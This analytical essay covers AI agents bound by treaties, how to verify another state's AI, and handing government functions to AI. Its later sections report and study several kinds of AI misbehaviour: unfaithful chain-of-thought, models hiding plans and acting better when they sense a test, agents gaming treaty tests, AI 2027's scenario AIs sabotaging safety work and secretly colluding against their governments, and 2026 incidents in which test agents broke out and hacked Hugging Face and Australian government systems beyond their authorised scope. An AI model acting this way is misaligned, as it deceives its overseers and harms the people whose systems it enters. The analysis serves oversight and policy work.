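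Language models can already write persuasive arguments about international law. The Jessup competition is a moot court, run by the students' association ILSA, in which law students argue an imaginary case between two states. Its organisers engaged two researchers, Damien Charlotin and Niccolò Ridi, to test AI models (ILSA, *From Bench Briefs to Bots*, 2025). *GenAI as an International Lawyer* (Charlotin and Ridi, 2025) describes how Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o wrote ten complete written arguments with little human help. The organisers mixed these with the students' work, and the judges did not know which were which. The AI entries consistently scored from average to superior, and a few were close to perfect. But the judges also noted factual errors, citations of sources that did not exist, and shallow legal analysis.

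A high score in a moot court is limited evidence that an AI agent would follow a treaty. Competitors write as advocates, and each team has to argue for both states. A model that does this well can build a good case for either answer, and an agent would need the same skill to excuse a breach. The experiment did not test whether the models could tell which side was right.

Maas and Olasunkanmi describe another test, in which GPT-4o decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. Precedent strongly influenced its decisions, but a sympathetic portrayal of the defendant did not. Law students showed the same pattern, unlike professional judges. Treaty partners might prefer an agent that follows precedent and ignores sympathy, although it could handle unusual cases badly.

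The models in these experiments are now old. O'Keefe and colleagues note in their workshop report that GPT-5 scored almost 20 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on LegalBench, the test of legal reasoning used in the domestic debate. Newer models would probably invent fewer citations and analyse cases more thoroughly. But greater skill makes it harder for human lawyers to spot a bad argument, because the agent can support it with better reasons.

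The law professors Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found a different weakness when they asked models about customary law. To identify a custom, a lawyer looks for what states generally do and for evidence that they do it because they consider it a legal duty. The models described this method correctly and gave plausible answers. But when Deeks and Hollis pressed them to explain how they had reached those answers, they found that the models had searched the literature in general and relied on unsuitable sources, such as reports by non-profit organisations.

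The later explanations also came from the models, so they may be inaccurate too. But they did not match the method the models had described as correct, which is enough to show that a model's account of its legal method can't be taken on trust. The experiment concerned customary law, where the evidence is unusually scattered, so an agent given the full text of a treaty might do better.

### Whether written reasoning can be trusted

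The decision loop produces a written chain of thought, which a government or tribunal could read afterwards. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects the process that led the model to its answer. If it is unfaithful, the agent could write a careful analysis of Article 4 that had little to do with why it sent the test messages.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the answers. When the hint led a model to switch to that answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and the reasoning of newer models may reveal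 such influences more or less often.

A sign that its ministry wanted a certain answer would be a treaty agent's equivalent of a hint. Models trained on human approval tend to agree with their users, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. An agent could adopt a strained reading of Article 4, or assume unlikely facts that made the order lawful, without recording that the ministry's wishes had influenced it.

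Punishing bad reasoning in training can make the problem worse. In experiments that Maas and Olasunkanmi cite, developers penalised models for openly planning to misbehave, and the models learned to leave the plan out of their written reasoning. Future models may not write their reasoning in words. Researchers have built models that reason in strings of numbers nobody can read.

A model sometimes needs its written steps to reach an answer, which gives some reason to trust them. In a long calculation, a false step usually leads to a wrong answer, so the steps that lead to a correct answer are more likely to reflect the model's actual reasoning. Maas and Olasunkanmi doubt this will help much in law, where a doubtful premise often makes it easier to reach the conclusion one wants.

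They also consider a more practical standard, which requires only that the parties can predict what the agents will do. People cannot read a human judge's mind either, but they trust her if she decides similar cases alike and does not favour her friends. Northland and Southland could test their agents in the same way, by ordering them to map the grid and then giving the same order with the countries reversed. An agent that permits test messages against Southland but condemns them against Northland is biased, whatever reasons it writes. This test is useful because it does not depend on faithful reasoning, but it can miss an agent that recognises the test and behaves better than usual. Investigators would also still need faithful records to find out what went wrong after a breach.

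A treaty could also rely less on the agent's reasoning. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) includes treaty-following AI in a survey of how legal and policy texts define AI agents. It argues that these definitions tend to describe the prediction of likely words as deliberation, and to leave out the engineering that determines what an agent can do, such as its permissions and the code that runs it. Northland could apply this argument by blocking its agents' connections to the known addresses of Southland's grid controllers. The block would work however the agent interpreted Article 4. But it would not cover unlisted addresses or stop the agent from tricking an engineer into giving it access, so the agent would still need to understand the rule.

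### Whether states would bind themselves

Governments may not want agents that can refuse their orders. Northland's generals might want to be able to shut down Southland's grid in a war, and the Pentagon's response to Anthropic's two restrictions shows how strongly a defence ministry can resist limits built into its software. A government would have agreed to a treaty limit itself, so the complaint that a private company was overruling elected leaders would no longer apply, but it could still object that equipment might wrongly refuse a lawful order in battle.

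States have accepted limits on useful weapons when they valued their rivals' restraint more than their own freedom to use those weapons. A treaty protecting power grids is therefore most likely between countries that both depend heavily on vulnerable grids. AI agents built to obey the treaty can make each side's commitment more believable, but they do not create the shared interest in having a treaty. Some major powers seem to see little shared interest in limiting autonomous weapons. At the Geneva talks, Russia and the United States opposed binding rules on these weapons, even though the rules would not have had to be built into the weapons themselves.

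Maas and Olasunkanmi argue that governments have a selfish reason to want treaty-following agents, since an agent that breaks treaties on its own initiative can expose its state to sanctions or retaliation that no leader chose to risk. This reason holds only if a government expects treaty-following agents to prevent more trouble than they cause by wrongly refusing orders.

### Leaving the treaty

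Most arms-control treaties let a party withdraw. If Northland lawfully left the grid treaty and its agents still refused to act against Southland's grid, they would be enforcing an obligation that no longer existed. But if the agents stopped following the treaty as soon as a minister told them that Northland had left, the treaty would give Southland no protection against a sudden attack.

A notice period would be a reasonable compromise. Northland would notify the treaty's official record-keeper, which would send a signed message to both countries' agents, and the limits would end 90 days later. Southland could use that time to negotiate or to disconnect its most exposed equipment.

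Even a clear notice period can lead to a dispute. The NPT requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it one day before it took effect. When it announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, it claimed it had to wait only one more day. Other governments disagreed about whether this was valid. An AI agent working for North Korea would have had to take a position on this, unless the treaty left the question to a tribunal.

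International law also lets a state suspend a treaty in some circumstances if the other side seriously breaches it. If Northland's agents could decide this for themselves, anyone could release them from their limits by faking an attack by Southland. The parties could require the tribunal to confirm the breach first, though a country under real attack might not be willing to wait.

Maas and Olasunkanmi raise the question of withdrawal but do not settle it. They hope the design could make promises to share the benefits of AI nearly irrevocable, which would reassure poorer countries. But a government may refuse to join a treaty it cannot leave, and its successors might have good reasons to change a policy they never chose.

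### Breaking the treaty by other means

A treaty-following agent does not stop its government from using other means. Northland could assign the intrusion to human hackers, ordinary attack software, or a contractor whose AI agent is not trained to follow the treaty. Article 4 forbids only the use of AI agents, so an attack by human hackers would not breach it. The parties could fix this by prohibiting such intrusions by any means and using treaty-following agents as one way to enforce the rule.

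The limits would still be useful if an attacker's alternatives to AI agents were worse. Human hackers are scarce, and some might refuse or tell a journalist. If a thousand AI agents could search a grid for weak points in a night while a human team would need a year, taking the agents away would give Southland much more time to notice and respond. But if human hackers could do the job nearly as well, the treaty would change little.

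A secret AI agent without the limits is a more serious threat, because it would have the same abilities as the restricted ones. Northland could show inspectors its treaty-following agents and run an unrestricted model in a hidden data centre. Maas and Olasunkanmi think a large data centre would be hard to hide, because it uses so much electricity and rivals already look for such sites. A smaller one might be enough for a single attack on a grid. Northland could also retrain an approved agent after the inspectors left, so Southland would need proof that the model in use is still the one it examined.

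## Checking whether another state's AI keeps to a treaty

Southland can examine Northland's AI agents before it signs the treaty on power grids, but it also needs to know which agents Northland uses afterwards. Verification is how one party to an agreement checks that another complies. Methods for verifying AI that depend on people already exist, but most of the stronger technical methods are still only designs.

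### Why software is harder to check than missiles

A long-range missile is large, takes a factory to build and can't be converted to another basic type overnight, so an inspector who counts ten in their silos can be fairly sure there will still be ten next week. She would learn much less from inspecting a drone, because the state being inspected could remove the need for an operator's approval with a software update an hour after she left. Governments will face this problem if they agree in 2028 on an instrument for autonomous weapons.

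A trained model is also just a file, and satellite images would not show Northland copying or altering it. Southland could establish a breach by finding one unauthorised agent, but it could not prove compliance by inspecting a hundred data centres and finding nothing, because there might be another it had not inspected. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, lists this uneven burden of proof among the main challenges for AI agreements.

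Inspection also exposes secrets. Southland's inspectors would learn most from the model itself, its training data and the orders it received. But an inspector who can read the model may be able to steal it, and one who sees how it recognises aircraft can help Southland's air force fool it. The more Northland reveals to prove compliance, the less secure it becomes, and this trade-off is especially bad for weapons. The Oxford report concludes that detailed rules for mobile AI devices in such fields face "severe political challenges".

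### How nuclear inspectors counted warheads without seeing them

The same trade-off arose under New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear forces until it expired in February 2026. An inspector at a missile base could pick a missile and count its warheads. The host covered the warheads first, so the inspector could see how many there were but not their design. If the host said an object was not nuclear, the inspector could check it with a radiation detector.

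Cryptographic techniques could do something similar with data. Lawfare explains that one party can run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that the result is correct, without showing the data. Northland could run a program that searches its agents' records for connections to Southland's grid controllers, and Southland would see only the number of connections. The nuclear inspector knew he was looking at a real missile, but Southland would need some other way to know that the records were genuine and complete.

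*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reviews three types of nuclear agreement and is fairly optimistic about AI. It argues that the foreseeable problems would be no worse than those arms control has already managed, provided that governments prepare. They would need secure, affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets, and an initial inspection system, even an incomplete one, that they could expand quickly once they had the political will. This argument mainly concerns AI development on thousands of specialised chips, so it is less reassuring about a targeting program on a drone. Political will can also disappear, as when New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed.

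### Declarations and incident reports

Northland could declare which agents it uses and for what, and report any incident in which one breaks the rules. Governments can do this now, and it reveals few secrets. But a declaration doesn't prove that Northland is telling the truth. The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting by developers does not replace outside checks, and the same applies to governments.

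Declarations are still useful because they make later discoveries easier to interpret. If Southland finds an agent that Northland never listed, it only has to show that the agent was missing from the list, not that it was dangerous. Incident reports are easier to check, since the victim has its own evidence. If Southland's engineers find five intrusions and Northland has reported two, Northland would have to explain the difference. This comparison would not reveal an intrusion that nobody notices.

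### Sampling the logs

The agents could also log every action and the legal reasoning they write out before taking it. Inspectors could not read millions of entries, but they can learn a lot from a random sample.

Suppose 1% of logged actions are breaches. The chance that one randomly chosen entry is lawful is 0.99, so the chance that 300 of them are all lawful is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Checking 300 entries therefore finds at least one breach with a probability of about 95%, however long the log is. Rarer breaches need far more checks:

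| Share of actions that are breaches | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 3% | About 30,000 |

A sample of 300 actions with no breaches is good evidence that breaches make up less than 1% of actions, but it does little to show that there are none. At a million actions a day, even a rate of 0.01% means 100 breaches a day. Inspectors would do better to concentrate on entries labelled as involving foreign networks, if they can trust the labels.

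The calculation also depends on reliable checks. If inspectors recognise only half of the breaches they examine, the 95% falls to about 78%. If they wrongly flag 1% of lawful actions, a sample of 300 will produce about three false alarms along with about three real breaches, which gives Northland an excuse to dismiss them all.

The most serious assumption is that the logs are complete. If Northland leaves the breaches out, no amount of sampling will find them. A partial remedy is to make Northland commit to its records before it knows which ones the inspectors will choose. It could give Southland a digital fingerprint of each day's log, a short code that changes if anybody alters an entry. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a design of this kind. Devices called network taps would capture the data travelling between computers, and inspectors would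 check random samples in a facility with no outside connections. Northland could not rewrite the captured records later, and would find it harder to leave anything out. But the taps would miss any computer without one.

### Tests that a model may recognise

The two governments could jointly test each other's agents by giving them orders that would breach the treaty and counting how often the agents refuse. Laboratories already run tests like this on their own models. A joint version would need agreed scenarios and a site where neither side could steal the other's model. The results would apply only to the model and situations tested, but these could include situations that have not yet come up in use and so do not appear in any log.

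But models may behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. The models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be under evaluation, and the study found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions less common. A treaty test could therefore make an agent look more law-abiding than it is, even if its government did not intend to cheat.

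A government might also cheat on purpose. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during a test. Northland could similarly train an agent to recognize treaty test scenarios and comply only in those. Inspectors could make tests harder to spot by replaying real orders from the logs with a few details changed, but Northland would have to show them those orders.

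### Proof of which model is running

Southland learns little from testing a model if Northland then uses a different one. A digital fingerprint could also help with this, because changing even one of the numbers that make up a model changes its fingerprint. The chip running the model could compute the fingerprint and sign it with a key built into the hardware. Southland would then compare it with the fingerprint of the model it tested, without receiving the model.

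Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that some of the necessary security features are already common in AI chips because they protect customers from hackers. A government that owns the chips is much harder to defend against than a hacker, because it can take them apart in its own laboratory. Today's AI chips would probably not withstand an attack by a state, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Northland may also distrust a chip from Southland's suppliers because the chip could contain a backdoor.

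Even a perfect proof of a model's identity does not prove that it behaves well. The same model can map a grid from public sources or break into it, depending on its instructions and on the passwords and tools it has, so the fingerprint would have to cover those too. It also would not rule out that Northland is running other models on other machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes encrypting a model so that only certain chips can run it. This would limit stray copies, but it also depends on the chips being secure enough.

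Which facts to prove is still an open question. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* asks governments and AI firms to say which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one claim. Amodo develops verification tools, so it has an interest in encouraging demand for them, but the request is sensible. A tool that distinguishes training a model from running one would not help Southland, which cares about what Northland's agents do.

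### Watching chips and data centres

Baker and colleagues also consider equipment outside the chips. Network taps could compare the data passing between chips with the work a data centre has declared. Sensors could measure its electricity use, and inspectors could rerun part of the declared work on computers they trust. If the declared work accounted for only 60% of the electricity, inspectors would ask what the rest was for.

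The Oxford report proposes a data centre that both sides have verified, where computers could analyse sensitive records without revealing them. But the two governments would have to inspect the building and its equipment together and keep guarding it afterwards.

Baker and colleagues think a full version of any one of these methods could eventually verify compliance, and that several together would cover one another's weaknesses. If three independent methods each had a 40% chance of exposing a secret programme, the chance of at least one exposing it would be about 78% (1 − 0.6^3). For now, though, they expect that a determined state could get around the methods based on chips and sensors. Much of the equipment either does not exist yet or has not been tested against serious attempts to cheat. Their working paper, which had not been peer reviewed, rests partly on 18 expert interviews.

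It also covers only activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Training a leading model qualifies, but a single break-in or a drone's onboard computer might not. Southland would therefore learn more from monitoring data centres about whether Northland is building a powerful new model than about which decisions Northland has handed to an existing one.

A device that reports on a chip could also be built to switch it off, and Northland would not want Southland to be able to shut down the computers in Northland's defence ministry. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. This protects Northland from a single hostile government, but it may also let Northland's allies block enforcement.

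### Whistleblowers and interviews

People who work on a secret programme can reveal things that no sensor would detect. Protected channels for whistleblowers need no new technology, and interviews with staff have precedents in other inspection systems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that witnesses can also report on compliance with loosely worded commitments. An engineer could tell inspectors that officers approve every recommendation without reading it, whereas a log would show only the approvals.

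It is hard to predict whether whistleblowers will come forward. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* predicts that they would, because states would sign its treaty only if many people were already worried about AI. That may be true of technology that people believe could kill everyone. An officer who thinks an attack on Southland's grid is good for his country has much less reason to report it. The absence of whistleblowers is therefore weak evidence that a state is complying. Inspectors would also need to confirm any single report, since it could be mistaken or planted by a rival.

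Delegation weakens this method. If AI agents take over most of the work of a 200-person cyber unit, perhaps ten possible witnesses remain, and a government could more easily choose those ten for loyalty. Spying can fill some of the gap, and governments already do it without needing the other side's consent. But a government that learns of a breach this way may not be able to prove it to anyone else without exposing its source.

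### What the inspectors in one draft treaty would check

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), shows how these methods could fit together. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from creating artificial superintelligence, defined as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The drafters say they are not experts in international law and describe their numbers as guesses.

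The draft would ban training a model with more than 10^24 calculations, and parties would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 in advance. A new body, the International Superintelligence Agency, would check compliance in several ways:

- Each party would register every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would give the chips' location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers, and parties would update it at least every 90 days.
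- At registered sites, the agency would check continuously what the chips were doing. It could use inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power and heat, and it could rerun declared work to see whether the results matched. If it could not tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to turn them off.
- If the agency had credible evidence about another site, a majority of its 15-member council could order an inspection. The host would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in, and each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.
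- Parties would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

These checks are far stricter than any that governments have accepted for AI, and the draft also allows military action against AI hardware as a last resort. But the draft would do little about delegation, because it limits AI development rather than the decisions governments delegate to AI. Northland could obey every article and still let an existing model choose bombing targets or break into Southland's grid, as long as the model was not a superintelligence.

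Southland could borrow some of these measures for its own treaty. A register of clusters would show where Northland's larger agents might be running. The 24-hour rule would work less well for agents than for hardware. Nobody can empty a large data centre in a day unnoticed, especially since the draft lets officials watch the site and search vehicles that leave, but Northland could replace a forbidden agent with an approved one in minutes. An inspection would detect the swap only if tamper-proof records from before the visit showed what had been running.

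### How far the US–China dialogue has got

The governments with the most advanced AI industries have begun discussing much more modest steps. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes talks on AI safety as one of the main results of the May 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Beijing. Officials discussed AI again during trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

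On 25 September, during Xi's visit to the United States, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. China calls it the China–U.S. AI Dialogue. According to the official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the dialogue is for exchanging views on AI's risks and benefits, and there will also be a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither quoted statement mentions verification.

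On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state media outlet Sputnik. Sharing methods could make joint tests easier later, but it does not let either country check the other's models. The two governments had promised another exchange in November, but it is unclear from public reports whether it took place.

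Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This sounds broader than Joe Biden and Xi's 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. The Chinese account promised greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

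Bessent's wording left the scope uncertain. In the same sentence, he spoke of "any military decisions" and "major military actions", and the second phrase would exclude many strikes. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

The incident channel is a more practical place to start. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country would be a likely reason to use it. Each government would first need to make its companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on which ones to share.

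Neither the United States nor China is fully ready for this. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. The main federal agency for testing AI has an annual budget of only $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China's government has wide powers over its technology companies, but it divides supervision among several bodies and has no central AI safety agency with a specific mandate.

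In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, the Chinese and Western scholars Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) consider how to turn broad goals into claims that the two countries could check. They caution that the possible methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing. Incident notification may be the easiest commitment to begin with. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network, China could compare the US report with the hospital's records without inspecting American data centres.

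## Handing whole functions of government to advanced AI

The agents discussed so far each do a limited job, such as running an election or mapping a power grid. A government could instead hand over a whole function, such as planning its defence, managing its economy or negotiating with its rivals. No government has done this, so the debate relies on scenarios, theories of why states serve their citizens, and observations of how today's agents behave.

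### One vote, two endings

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) imagine a US company, OpenBrain, that uses its own AI to speed up AI research while a Chinese project, DeepCent, follows two months behind. By September 2027 OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, a model that does AI research better than any human. Safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their work so that it can build a successor loyal to itself. The evidence is circumstantial, and stopping its use would give up OpenBrain's lead. After someone leaks a memo to the press, the government sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

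The scenario has two endings, and in each the committee splits 6–4. If two members changed sides, one ending would become the other.

In the race ending, the committee votes to continue. A few quick fixes make the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve it. Agent-5 gives superb advice and mostly follows the rules, so the committee keeps expanding its powers. In 2028 it convinces US commanders that China is building terrifying new weapons, while China's AI makes the same case about the US in Beijing. The commanders set aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop. In 2030 the AI kills almost everyone. Kokotajlo and colleagues place the loss of control earlier, around December 2027, when the economy is booming and nothing has visibly gone wrong.

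In the slowdown ending, the committee votes to reassess. OpenBrain stops the copies of Agent-4 from sharing thoughts, brings in dozens of outside researchers, catches the copies contradicting one another and shuts the model down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read. It makes research about 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. A second turning point comes in early 2028, when the president can seek a deal with China but chooses to race. By April OpenBrain has a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans in every field, and AI systems have written most of the evidence that it is safe.

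Both endings therefore transfer a great deal of power:

| Function | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Advising leaders | Agent-5 advises most senior officials, who almost always accept its recommendations | The president and OpenBrain's chief executive consult Safer-3, and diplomats hear Safer-4 through earpieces |
| Defence | Agent-5 enters the armed forces and arms industry, and its proposals cover intelligence, espionage and command | AI systems design drones, missiles and robots and direct the factories that make them |
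| Economy | Agent-5 is the central planner of special economic zones | AI systems run similar zones, and copies in government manage the loss of jobs |
| Diplomacy | The two countries' AI systems propose the peace treaty | The two AI systems bargain with each other directly |
| Who can overrule the AI | In practice, nobody | A committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials |

### A treaty that enforces itself

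The peace treaty works much the same way in both endings. The American and Chinese systems design a joint successor, Consensus-1, to enforce the treaty, and chips that can run only Consensus-1. Both countries then replace their old chips at the same pace, under international monitoring.

Neither country has to trust the other. If one breaks the treaty when 30% of the chips are in place, it has to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that runs Consensus-1, as well as all of its rival's infrastructure. Inspectors don't have to find every hidden data centre, because once Consensus-1 runs on most of a country's computers, it will search for the rest. Consensus-1 would act against a government that broke the treaty, which goes well beyond agents that refuse to breach one.

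In the race ending, the agreement is a sham because Consensus-1 serves a compromise between the goals of the two AI systems, without either government knowing. In the slowdown ending, the Chinese system secretly offers to betray China in return for a share of the resources in space. Safer-4 reports the offer to the White House, and the two systems write a decoy treaty that appears to give both countries nearly everything they want. Consensus-1 enforces both the decoy and the secret deal. Around 2030, China's AI sabotages the government's attempt to suppress protests, and the government falls.

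The enforcement method is equally strong in both endings, so it cannot explain why one is better for Americans. The difference is that Safer-4 told its government the truth. China's AI did not tell its leaders the truth about what they had signed, and inspecting the chips would not have revealed it.

### How much weight the scenario can bear

*AI 2027* is a story, so it isn't evidence that any of this will happen. Co-author Eli Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted it to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be, although each added detail makes a story less likely to come true. Its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. In early 2026, the team graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measured progress had been about two-thirds as fast as in the scenario.

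MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a commentary from a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, considers only the race ending realistic and finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending. Kokotajlo and colleagues partly agree, calling their own assumptions about making AI safe optimistic, and they do not recommend the choices in either ending. They also leave open whether the committee in the slowdown ending would ever give up its power. It could use that power to end democracy, much like officials who plot a coup with obedient agents.

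In July 2026 co-author Thomas Larsen and others called for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, which would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Rodriguez and Cox describe a new scenario the group prefers, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which such a deal delays superintelligence until 2040 and keeps the process reversible.

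### Losing influence without a revolt

The race ending needs an AI with secret goals. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their governments even if every AI system did what its users asked. Applied to the state, the argument runs as follows:

1. States serve their citizens partly because of elections and courts, and partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and staff offices.
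2. AI could eventually do most of that work and generate most of the revenue.
3. A government that no longer needs its citizens loses little by neglecting them, and they lose the power to withhold their cooperation.
4. Elections may continue, but they decide less if politicians rely on AI to tell them what to enact, how to draft it and what the law already is.
5. States that keep people in charge risk falling behind rivals that do not, so each has a reason to hand over more.
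6. Citizens can therefore lose their influence without any revolt by the machines.

The evidence for the first premise is historical. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers' dependence on their subjects for taxes and soldiers helped make states more responsive. They also point to "rentier states", which are funded by income such as oil revenue, so they need less from taxpayers and often give them less say.

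Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy of taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income would move the problem from the economy to the state. Citizens who once funded the government would depend on it for money, which would give it leverage over them. They might be unable to influence its decisions even if they were richer than ever.

*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticizes such gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. The assumption matters most for the second premise. If progress stalls while agents still need human colleagues, the state will still need its citizens. A temporary pause would only delay the outcome the argument predicts, though it would give legislatures time to respond.

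The comparison with oil is also weaker than it first appears. Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic, probably because its institutions were already strong. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over many decades and did not find that growing reliance on resources made them more autocratic. Pensioners are another counterexample. They do little paid work and receive a lot of public money, yet politicians court them because they vote. But Norway and every state that pays pensions still rely on human police, soldiers and clerks, so these cases don't show what happens when a government can do without nearly everyone.

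Citizens would have AI advisers too, but good advice does not replace bargaining power. Loyal advisers could warn them that their influence was slipping and help them organise, and Kulveit and colleagues include AI delegates of this kind among their possible remedies. A trade union, for example, may understand its employer's plans perfectly and still lose if a strike no longer stops production.

### The case for handing over

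Supporters can point to how badly people govern. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), a study of US asylum decisions, Jaya Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found that a Colombian applicant in Miami had an 88% chance of success before one judge and a 5% chance before another in the same court. An AI system would apply one standard to every applicant, and a legislature could correct a faulty standard everywhere at once.

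Capable AI would also give governments expertise that most have never been able to afford. A poor country's tax office may have only a handful of auditors to check multinational companies with hundreds of lawyers. With AI agents, it could check every return, explain each decision in the taxpayer's own language and answer appeals the same day. Kulveit and colleagues, who fear the long-term result, concede that an AI-run state might have less crime, more revenue and better services. They also expect less petty corruption, a benefit Edi Rama promised from Albania's AI minister.

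Peace between rivals would be the greatest benefit. The political scientist James Fearon pointed out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that states can end up in wars both would rather avoid because they can't trust each other's promises. Treaty-following agents are meant to ease this problem. If both sides' forces ran on a system that neither could retrain alone, a promise made today would still bind a stronger and more ambitious government in twenty years.

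Refusing to delegate does harm too. People will keep losing asylum cases because of which judge they were assigned, and leaders will keep starting wars that both sides regret. Supporters therefore only have to show that AI would govern better than people do, which is much easier than showing it would govern perfectly. But AI can reduce these harms only if it stays within the authority it was given.

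### Whether today's agents stay within their authority

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills on computers meant to be isolated. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models reached the internet and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model, running with reduced safeguards, was mainly responsible. METR, an independent research group, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

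The AI systems were authorised to try to pass the test, but no one had asked or authorised them to attack Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that they were looking for answers that would help them pass, and that OpenAI found no malicious intent.

OpenAI could have caught the behaviour earlier. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour emerged in May and that OpenAI concluded alignment had failed as much as security had. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or did not act on several signs of models breaking out of their test environments. METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). For the earlier weeks, the public has to rely mostly on the company's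 own account.

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent given the harmless task of finding figures on public spending on medicines gained access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It viewed unpublished aggregate statistics and internal file names, but the portal held no individual patients' data, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

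The portal belongs to Services Australia, the successor to the department that ran Robodebt. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed an address meant for tips from the public, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days later.

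OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He agreed that Services Australia might never have noticed the breach without the email. By then, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government sites, and it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

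OpenAI has made some improvements. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training and told the state of New South Wales about a later breach within 48 hours. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar cases in Australia, though its agents have broken into other organisations' systems.

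OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The company found the problem before release and accepted the commercial cost, which is some evidence that testing can work. It is also evidence that a leading developer could not yet make its newest model reliably stay within the limits of a task.

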